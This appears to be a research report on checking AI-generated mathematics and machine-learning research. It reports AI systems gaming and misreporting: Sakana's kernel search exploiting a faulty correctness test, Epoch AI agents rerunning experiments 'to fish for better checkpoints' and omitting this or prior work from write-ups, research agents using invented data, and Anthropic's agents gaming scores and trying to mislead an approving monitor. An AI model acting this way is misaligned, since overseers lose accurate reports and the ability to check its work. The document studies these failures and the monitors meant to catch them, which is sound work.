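The team initially counted nine new solutions. It had cut the count to five when it first posted the paper, and to four by 5 February 2026, after the paper was public. Each cut was made because a solution was already in the literature, not because of mathematical errors. The solution dropped after posting answered part of problem 935, and the first version of the paper had already remarked that experts would know the argument. The team and its outside advisers therefore caught four of the five known false claims of novelty before publication and missed one. That is a detection rate of at most 80%, since more earlier solutions may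 turn up. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, still gives the uncorrected count of five new and eight known solutions.

For five of the nine known results, Aletheia had found the solution in the literature, which is useful work if the write-up describes it as a literature search. One of these was Problem 333, which briefly drew attention on social media as a problem that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved. The DeepMind team could correct this quickly because Aletheia had already found the answer. It follows from a theorem that Erdős published with Donald Newman in 1977, before he posed the question.

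The other four are more troubling because Aletheia presented its own proofs, and people then found the same results elsewhere. Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's Olympiad team. The answer to Problem 1089 was in a remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they were answering one of Erdős's questions.

The team searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to see whether it had copied these solutions. For problem 1089, the agent never opened the 1981 paper, but it mentioned a sequel by two of the same people many times. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution. Even a lab with full access to its own records may be unable to tell rediscovery from copying, because logs show which pages an agent opened during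 a run but not what the model absorbed in training.

Human mathematicians rarely duplicate one another this often. The team argues that many of these problems were open because they were obscure, and that their solutions are so simple that they would have drawn no attention if a person had found them. It thinks it plausible that people found the remaining four solutions long ago and didn't bother to publish them, so it calls its classification an upper bound on novelty.

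Correctness is therefore a poor guide to whether a result is fit to announce. If DeepMind had checked the proofs perfectly but done nothing else, it would have announced 63 solutions. Of these, 50 answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask and nine were already known, so 59 of the announcements (94%) would have been misleading. Generalists could reduce the number of answers to check, but the lab needed specialists, and sometimes the particular people who knew a problem's history, to assess the few that were left.

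### Results from newer systems

Aletheia ran on a base model from November 2025, so the share of flawed proofs is now the most outdated figure. DeepMind's next large attempt on the Erdős problems used Lean to avoid flawed proofs. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaProof Nexus on the 353 Erdős problems that had formal statements at the time. It solved nine (2.5%), at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

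The comparison with Aletheia's 0.6% is rough. The 353 problems were a different selection, and the nine solutions belong to only seven numbered entries, because the team counted parts of the same entry separately. Two of the nine solve variants of the main question.

Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the system's best failed attempts often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. The system kept doing this even when told not to. Other attempts relied on invented lemmas that the system described as established results. A human grader might have accepted some of these attempts had they been written in prose, but Lean flags the missing proof each time.

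Misread questions were still a problem under the new method, so experts on the team had to confirm after each success that the Lean statement matched the original problem. Problem 125 asks whether a certain set of whole numbers has positive density, and the system first found a proof using natural density. Natural density is the limit, as N grows, of the share of numbers up to N that belong to the set, and it exists only if that share settles down. The intended notion was lower density, roughly the lowest level to which the share keeps returning, which exists even if the share never settles. After the correction, the system solved the intended version. In another case, it proved a statement about real-valued functions from a list of problems by the mathematician Ben Green, who then explained that he had meant complex-valued functions. The system later settled that version with some human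 help.

The team also had Gemini translate 492 open questions about number sequences into Lean. As a safeguard, the system had to prove that each formal definition produced the sequence's known first few terms before it could attempt the question. Manual review then confirmed that 44 of the questions it proved (8.9% of the 492) were correctly formalised and previously unproven. The paper does not give the number of proofs reviewed, so the share that failed is unknown. DeepMind has not published newer stage-by-stage figures to compare with Aletheia's. For its October release, OpenAI published figures only for the equivalent of the first and last stages.

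As models improve, a smaller share of their correct answers should turn out to be old. A weak system mostly solves problems that nobody has seriously tried, and the answers to those may already exist in a forgotten remark. A system that can disprove the unit-distance conjecture is working on questions whose solution could hardly have gone unnoticed. It may still borrow a key idea without credit, as specialists said of OpenAI's results in August, and finding a borrowed idea inside a new proof takes more knowledge of the field than finding the same theorem in an old paper.

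## Machine-learning experiments run and written up by AI agents

Much of AI labs' research is experimental, and Lean cannot check an experiment. A machine-learning paper typically reports what happened when somebody ran a program, such as a new training method raising a model's score from 60% to 63%. That claim is correct only if the program did what the paper describes, used the data the paper names and made a fair comparison. Running without crashing does not show that a program met these conditions, and Kong and colleagues note that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm.

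AI agents now do a good deal of the work in machine-learning experiments. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, agents at AI companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Those people need accurate reports from the agents to judge well.

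### Sakana AI's CUDA kernels

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics chip. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. Training a large model runs the same kernels many times, so faster ones save money. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

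The system wrote many candidate kernels, tested whether each gave the right output, timed the ones that passed, and used the fastest as starting points for more. It relied on the test to reject kernels that were fast but wrong.

Sakana published the code, and people on X ran it. One kernel that Sakana had listed as about 150 times faster was about three times slower. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he pasted the code into the model o3-mini, asked what was wrong with it, and got the bug identified in 11 seconds. He added that Sakana had benchmarked the kernel twice with wildly different results, and that this should have made the company stop and think.

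By the end of the week Sakana had itself reported that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, and other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, said it had made the test harder to exploit, and promised to revise its paper.

A simplified example shows how a program can pass such a test by accident. The test runs the standard code to get the right answer, then runs the new kernel and compares the outputs. When the standard code finishes, the chip may assign the memory holding its answer, with the contents intact, to the next program that requests memory. A kernel that requests memory and writes nothing to it can then return the standard code's answer. It passes the test and is extremely fast because it has done no work. A search that rewards speed will keep this kernel and build on it,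 although nobody told it to cheat. Filling the memory with junk before each run would reveal that the kernel computes nothing.

The test in this example is unfaithful in the sense used for Lean, because it checks what is in memory at the end, while the claim is about what the kernel computed. In Sakana's case, the 150-fold improvement was also a warning, since engineers have spent years tuning PyTorch's standard operations. It was a good reason to read that kernel first.

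More capable models still game tests. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar exercise with Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model had to modify a small image-recognition network to make it train faster while still reaching 94% accuracy. According to the title, Fable 5 was the best both at the task and at specification gaming, which means following a task's literal instructions while defeating its purpose.

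### Lucky runs in Epoch AI's test

Test scores from Sakana's system misled its developers. In a 2026 experiment by the research group Epoch AI, the scores were real, but the agents' reports left out how the agents had obtained them.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new method for post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model after its initial training on text. The agents had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their gains with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen SDPO. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access, and it had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

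GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Claude Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance at all.

On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% by comparing scores after similar training times and counting only the part of the method that fell within the task. Even that small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

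Both agents reported more than this. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation between them. According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both agents recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model from during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol's did not mention them.

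An agent that reports only its best run can make a useless method look like an improvement. Suppose the existing method scores 60% on average, a new method makes no difference, and chance moves each run's score by about one point (one standard deviation). The best of ten runs of the new method will score about 61.5% on average, and the best of 50 about 62.3%. Anyone who reloads the saved model will get the same score, so that check won't reveal the problem. A reader needs to know how many runs the agent made, or needs fresh runs of both methods.

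The write-ups overstated the novelty of the work in much the same way. They described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that the agents' reasoning showed they had drawn on. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups were not directly untrue, so a reviewer could check every sentence against the records and find nothing false. To catch the omission, the reviewer would have to use the records to list every run and source the agent had used, then check whether the write-up accounted for them.

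Owen and Bye do not settle whether the agents intended to cheat, and the behaviour could also reflect confusion or incoherence. Either way, a lab needs a person to examine each result, and Owen and Bye point out that this undercuts the value of using the agents.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished its write-up, and they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It searched the starting code for "SDPO", yet it never mentioned SDPO in its write-up or said that the method built on existing work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and described a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. Owen and Bye could recognise Astra's source at once because SDPO was the answer to their test. Staff who had asked an agent to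 invent something new would not know which paper to look for.

The test covers only one human invention, so the agents' scores apply to one task rather than to AI research in general. The evidence for the omissions is stronger because they appeared in the work of models from two companies and Epoch AI had transcripts showing them.

### Two unpublished questions

Epoch AI could score its agents because their task was to improve a number. Many research questions have no such measure, and developers of automated research systems have often relied on peer review instead. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that a manuscript by The AI Scientist, a system that performs the whole research process, passed the first round of review at a machine-learning workshop. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so passing its review is weak evidence of quality.

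Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point to a further weakness: papers are cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. For a more demanding test, they gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' own authors grade the results as they would grade NeurIPS submissions. These graders had spent months on the same questions, and the agents could not look up the answers.

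The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for graphics chips. They searched the literature, repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a fault in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected at least one agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, but the agents completed the engineering without help.

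Both papers failed anyway. On a scale of 1 to 6, one got a 2 and the other a 1.

The paper that got a 1 concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions about tables of data, such as patient records, from a set of examples. Its predictions can get worse without warning when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly, and that used something particular to this type of model. The agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals offer no advantage.

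Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the agent's paper, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried do not work. But he disagreed that this meant no other signal could work, calling that a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent instead proposed an alarm based on the model's confidence in its predictions. Nguyen recognised this as either an existing method or part of another one, but he could not tell which because the body of the paper and an appendix described different procedures.

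He also questioned the comparisons. The agent's alarm beat two leading detectors on artificially altered data, but the agent had written its own version of one of them even though the original code was public. On real data, the alarm's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 (random guessing scores 0.5), and the paper did not compare it with the two detectors on that data.

The other question was whether developers can break a model's personality into separate traits and control each one by editing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. David Africa of the AI Security Institute gave this paper a 2. The agent gave no reason for choosing its five traits, which included cheerful and formal, and its results did not hold up when it extended the work to ten. It trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list of typical vocabulary.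 Africa called this measure weak and potentially circular, since a model can pick up cheerful people's vocabulary from its training text without becoming more cheerful in any other way. He also found the data small and poorly justified, and the prose so hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

Readers who knew the subject as well as Nguyen and Africa did could see most of these faults in the papers. AI reviewers spotted many of them too. One of the agents' own review tools flagged Nguyen's main point, that six hand-designed signals could not establish a general absence of advantage. But such tools listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

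The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that this tool cannot be trusted on its own. However, the agents' own reviewer may not have been any better at judging papers. Both papers deserved rejection, so a tool that rejects everything would have done just as well. The reviewer would also have to be tested on sound papers to show that it can tell them from flawed ones.

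Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to tell a better story. The agents began with ambitious claims and gave them up when the experiments failed. Some collaborators thought that settling on a negative result so early resembled gaming the task, but the papers did report the failures. Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in the logs where helper agents invented or misrepresented results. The coordinating agent, which had been instructed to double-check the helpers' work, caught all five, and none reached the final papers.

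This looks very different from what Epoch AI saw, and the choice of model does not explain the difference. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. The same model left its reruns out of its write-up for Epoch AI. One possible reason is that Epoch AI set a score to beat, which a lucky run can do, but luck helps less in writing a convincing paper. This is a guess from very few runs, but it suggests that a lab should not assume a model will report one kind of work honestly because it did so with another.

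The rejections warrant some caution. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The instructions required the agents to produce a paper, whereas DeepMind's Aletheia could return nothing. Some of the study's core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. That limit may also have lowered the model's score in Epoch AI's test.

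### Papers checked against their code

Nguyen and Africa judged finished papers. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025), developers at the University of Tokyo compared their system's papers with the underlying code and experimental results. They were unusually well placed to do this because the system works by improving on an existing paper, and Miyai was an author of two of the three papers they gave it.

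They asked only whether each manuscript described the work accurately, leaving aside whether the work was important enough to publish. Between this review and their wider report on the system's risks, they describe the following kinds of error:

- numbers that the experiments had not produced
- claims that the results did not support
- misinterpretations of results
- unsuitable or inaccurate citations
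- fabricated descriptions of the work, which were hard to detect

The system wrote 18 papers, six for each starting paper. The developers scored them all with DeepReviewer, an AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript, and separately chose the best paper in each group of six by examining the text, results and code. For one starting paper, they chose a manuscript that DeepReviewer had given 6 out of 10, although others had scored 6.25 and 6.50. They found more invented numbers and claims in the higher-scoring papers.

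A fabricated result may well raise a paper's review score, because an extra experiment makes the paper look more thorough and a reviewer without the files cannot tell that nobody ran it. The system also revised its drafts in response to AI reviews. Miyai and colleagues warn of review-score hacking, where a system raises its review score without improving the research.

Agents4Science, a conference with AI reviewers, rejected earlier versions of the papers. The reviewers generally called the work technically sound. The weaknesses that Miyai and colleagues singled out from the reviews were small improvements, modest novelty, too few comparisons and thin theory, all criticisms that a reader can make from the manuscript alone.

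The system's procedure also has the same selection effect that inflated the scores in Epoch AI's test. After implementing an idea, the system modifies the code for up to 50 rounds and stops as soon as a version beats the original method. If none of the modifications helped, but each had a one in ten chance of beating the original by luck, the chance that at least one of 50 would do so is 99.5%. Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that the system may have found some of its successful solutions only by chance.

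One of their remedies was to have software convert part of the results files directly into the paper's tables, so that the model no longer copied those numbers itself. This significantly reduced transcription errors, but it can't prevent a paper from reporting an accurate number from an unrepresentative run.

### What logs and code add

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much a reviewer gains from seeing the records. They first looked for hidden faults in two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The systems had to write programs that decide whether a string of coloured shapes satisfies a secret rule, a task invented for the study so that it could not have appeared in any model's training data.

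One of their experiments was designed to catch systems that look at the test answers. In some runs, they secretly reversed 30% of the labels in the test data. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 70%, because every reversed label would count as a mistake. A clearly higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels in training.

Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit in one of its 20 runs, scoring 71%. The code showed that it had tested its program on only part of the data, where luck has a larger effect, and had not looked at the labels. In another run, it made up data, according to its logs, to work faster. That run scored 66%, below the limit, so the trap alone would not have caught it. Neither run's paper disclosed the change. The AI Scientist v2 also used partial or invented data in several runs, sometimes without disclosing it.

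In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 datasets of varying difficulty and asked it to choose four to test on. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest group when it could see the best existing score on each dataset, compared with 18% when it couldn't. A reader of the finished paper would see four reasonable datasets but couldn't tell that the system had passed over harder ones.

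The third fault was in how the systems decide which experiment to write up. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection mechanism five candidate projects, then reversed the order of their test scores while leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. A sound procedure would make the same choice both times, because researchers should use the test data only once, after choosing a method. Both systems favoured the candidates with high test scores, even when the other scores were poor. A system that selects projects this way reports the attempt that happened to score best on the test data, whether or not the bias is deliberate.

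Luo and colleagues then had a language model audit the systems' work for such faults. The auditor classified 51% of cases correctly when given only the paper, and 74% when also given the logs and code. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are justified, rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

The table below gives the detection and false-alarm rates implied by those figures if half of the cases contained a fault. The last two columns apply these rates to 1,000 papers, 100 of them faulty.

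| What the auditor sees | Detection rate | False alarms among sound cases | Faulty papers flagged | Sound papers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 45% | 43% | 45 of 100 | about 390 of 900 |
| Paper, logs and code | 78% | 30% | 78 of 100 | 270 of 900 |

When the auditor sees only the paper, about 10% of the flagged papers are faulty, the same share as in the whole collection, so the flags barely help the lab find faulty papers. When the auditor also sees the logs and code, the share rises to 22%, but people would still have to check 348 flagged papers, and 22 faulty ones would be missed.

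Today's models are far stronger than those of 2025 and would do better at auditing the records. But no model can recover missing information from the manuscript alone. If an agent made 50 runs and reported one, the other 49 are only in the logs.

Different faults leave their traces in different places:

| Fault | Where a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|
| Reporting the luckiest of many runs | A log of every run, including the discarded ones |
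| Testing on partial or invented data | The code that loads the data |
| Exploiting a faulty correctness test | The kernel and the test's own code, or a rerun under a different test |
| Presenting an earlier method as new | The agent's notes and searches, or a specialist's knowledge |
| Drawing too broad a conclusion | The paper itself, if a specialist reads it |

Logs would have done little to help Sakana, because they would have recorded that the faulty kernels passed. Somebody had to read the code or run it another way to find the faults. Logs also would not have settled Nguyen's main objection, which was to the reasoning.

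Reading logs also takes time, because an agent that works for six days leaves far more text than the paper it writes. Kirgis and colleagues used AI to help with their log analysis, and they credit seven contributors in addition to the core team that led it. They caution that log readers may more readily notice the failures they expect. Some questions need much less reading. For example, the computing records contain the number of training runs regardless of what the agent wrote about them, and a script can compare that number with the one in the paper.

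Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with any paper produced by an autonomous system. A lab already has both for its own agents' work, so it only needs to keep them and give its reviewers access.

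## Alignment research by AI agents at Anthropic

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Labs can check some of this research by measurement, for example by counting how often a model lies before and after a change to its training. Other alignment research can't be checked this way. Nobody can yet run the experiment that would show whether today's safety methods will work on a far more capable model, so researchers have to judge arguments about it instead.

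In tests Anthropic ran in 2026, Claude agents beat human researchers at raising scores. But when the company asked models to pick the better of two research proposals, nearly all of them did about as well as chance.

### The first automated researchers

Anthropic's first trial, reported in April 2026, was on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a less capable model trains a more capable one. Researchers use this to study how people might supervise AI systems that outperform them. According to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Built AI to Solve Alignment. The AI Tried to Cheat* (2026), nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code, at a total cost of $18,000.

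The agents' score was the share of a performance gap that their method recovered. Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model would answer 80% correctly if it learned from the right answers. A method that gets the strong model to 70% using only the weak model's answers has recovered half the gap. Claude's agents recovered 97%, compared with 23% for human researchers. The agents also tried to game the evaluation in four ways.

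TokenFeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world* reports that Anthropic considered this problem unusually well suited to automation because, unlike most real alignment problems, it was clearly defined and measurable. As the title indicates, Claude's success on the benchmark did not carry over to more realistic conditions.

When agents can produce and test ideas this easily, evaluation becomes what limits the research. Progress then depends on whether a higher score means a better method.

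### Ten failures with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a broader trial with more safeguards. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known failures, one at a time, in small open models.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth |
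| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a prompt designed to get past its safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Acquires resources covertly or does harm for an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something that contradicts its own beliefs |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source in front of it does not support |
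| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote the code. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and tried again. Agents were not allowed to train the model to imitate a stronger one, so any gain had to come from the method.

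The score combined results on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. They then took the geometric mean, which is zero if even one result fails to improve. A method that closes 90%, 60% and 0% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent cannot score well by exploiting one easy benchmark. This mattered because agents given only one benchmark made gains that did not generalise.

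The scores rose for all ten failures, but by different amounts. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best method closed 85% of the gap for deception. For sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap in two of the runs that Chen and colleagues used to test its components.

### Checks on the scores

A model could resist jailbreaks by refusing every request, but it would be useless, so Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following. A method could still have damaged abilities they did not measure, such as writing code.

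The researchers also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, using the operating system to block access. The top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains remained when the researchers used leading methods to retrain models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

The last test used Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and grades the model's responses. The methods reduced the bad behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length. This is stronger evidence than the results on the hidden benchmark, because Chen and colleagues had used that benchmark to decide which methods to take forward but had not used Petri to select anything.

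A side experiment showed why a lab needs more than one kind of test. Two additional agents could use a method only if an AI judge considered it sufficiently novel. Their methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. Under Petri, however, the novel method was much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

Chen and colleagues also guarded against the kind of overstated write-up that Epoch AI's agents had produced. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, and the system then froze the text so the agent could not invent a rationale afterwards. One AI monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, and another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed materially. All 1,601 methods went through this faithfulness check before training, which was too many for any human staff to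 check.

After each run, another monitor searched the agents' full records for cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents had built training data to resemble a benchmark, and in eight they had tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. Some methods fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported.

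The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, and because the agents were the same model, it may have shared their blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A lab could measure the monitor's detection rate by planting cheating in some of the records.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

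For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and Chen's team implemented each one and trained the model with it three times.

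The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents reached 85% and the human researchers 20%. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's other abilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics chips, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, less than the $150 the project paid for one hour of a human researcher's time.

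Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people submitted an idea and never saw a result, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. Researchers at leading labs might have done better with more time and stronger incentives. The comparison shows that repeated trial and error beats a single informed guess, but not that Claude has better ideas than an alignment researcher who can also experiment.

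Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so a person's ideas about where to begin seem to add little when the goal is already expressed as a number.

People still picked the ten failures, tested the benchmarks and set the rules. They could only pick failures that researchers had already noticed and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the ways this approach could go wrong, because agents have nothing to optimise without a benchmark.

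They also tried the approach on a model close to Anthropic's own products. In about 60 hours, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model after its full alignment training. This time the agent was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The score also covers only the same ten failures.

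### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could recognise the better of two proposals for safety research, to find out how they do without a benchmark to guide them. The study started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have led to these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer them. One question was what research would help if a model's defences scored well on benchmarks but new attacks kept getting through. The final set had 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

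Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience provided the expert labels. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then looked for pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. After limiting how often any proposal could appear, they had 92 pairs.

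To estimate how well a human expert would do, they compared these answers with scores from the two researchers who had discussed the same question separately. Those scores favoured the same proposal as the answers 77% of the time. The models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

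Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

A score as low as 41% can come from bad luck or from a consistent bias. Baig and colleagues found one such bias in the models they tested, which focused on how well a proposal answered its question even though the instructions told them not to. They did this especially when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it agreed with the experts on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

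Readers of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the comparison with humans was unfair because the researchers had talked to each other before settling on their answers and the models had not. One of the project's authors conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. But the author thought that giving a model more time to reason was a better equivalent than having models talk to each other. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, though most of the other models did not improve. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion.

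Models do much better when the test scores their judgement by results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended research problems. Each designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI did all the coding. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, although the margin of error ranges from a small advantage to a fourfold one. The model could learn from each experiment before designing the next, whereas in TASTE it had to judge a plan that nobody had carried out.

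### Experts as a standard

The 77% figure measures how often experts agree, which is different from how often they are right. A simple model shows how the two are related. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

**agreement = q² + (1 − q)²**

If agreement is 77%, q is about 87%. About 13% of the labels would then be wrong, so even a perfect judge would score only about 87% on the test. A model that scored 80% might already be as good as the people who made the labels.

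The 92 pairs were also unusually easy. Before the discussions and without filtering, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Under the same simple model, that rate implies that each expert is right about 62% of the time. A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 68% of the time, so a lab could not fix the problem just by adding a few reviewers.

Discussion alone did not help either. Agreement afterwards was 49% across all levels of confidence. It rose to 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. A lab can therefore ask its experts how confident they are and give little weight to judgments made with low confidence.

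In the discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and another 9% because one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time and a literature search would reduce these. More careful reading would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

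All of this assumes that experts make mistakes independently. But the ten researchers came from only two organisations, a fellowship and a research centre, and Baig and colleagues warn that the researchers' views may not represent the field. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would produce useful research.

### Plausible but wrong safety research

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that an error in alignment research could lead a lab to release a dangerous system, a more serious result than the embarrassment of an error in a mathematics paper. The paper considers a plan in which a lab uses AI agents to build safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, for each new generation of agents. The lab gradually automates more of the research, and hands the agents the main responsibility for it once they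 outperform people at every relevant task. The paper argues that this plan could convince researchers that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

John Wentworth doubts that checking is generally easy, which raises the same concern. Training could make errors even harder to spot, because an agent that learns from human approval learns to produce whatever its reviewers find convincing.

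Bowkis and colleagues add that the errors will tend to point in the same direction, because the agents share weights, training methods and data, their studies share assumptions, and the people reading them share biases. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model is dangerous and that each of five safety tests has a 20% chance of missing this. If the misses are independent, all five tests will miss the danger about one time in 3,000. If every test depends on the same mistaken assumption, such as that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, all five will miss it 20% of the time. A conclusion that treated these tests as independent would then be far too confident, even if each test's reported error rate were correct.

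Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human alignment research contains undetected errors too, so AI research should be compared with what people would produce in the same time. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sets the standard at AI that can do this research at least as well as the best human experts. A lab with such AI could match what it would have achieved with people alone, and do so much faster. Carlsmith thinks speed may be essential, because making highly capable AI safe could take a huge amount of difficult work and human experts are slow and scarce.

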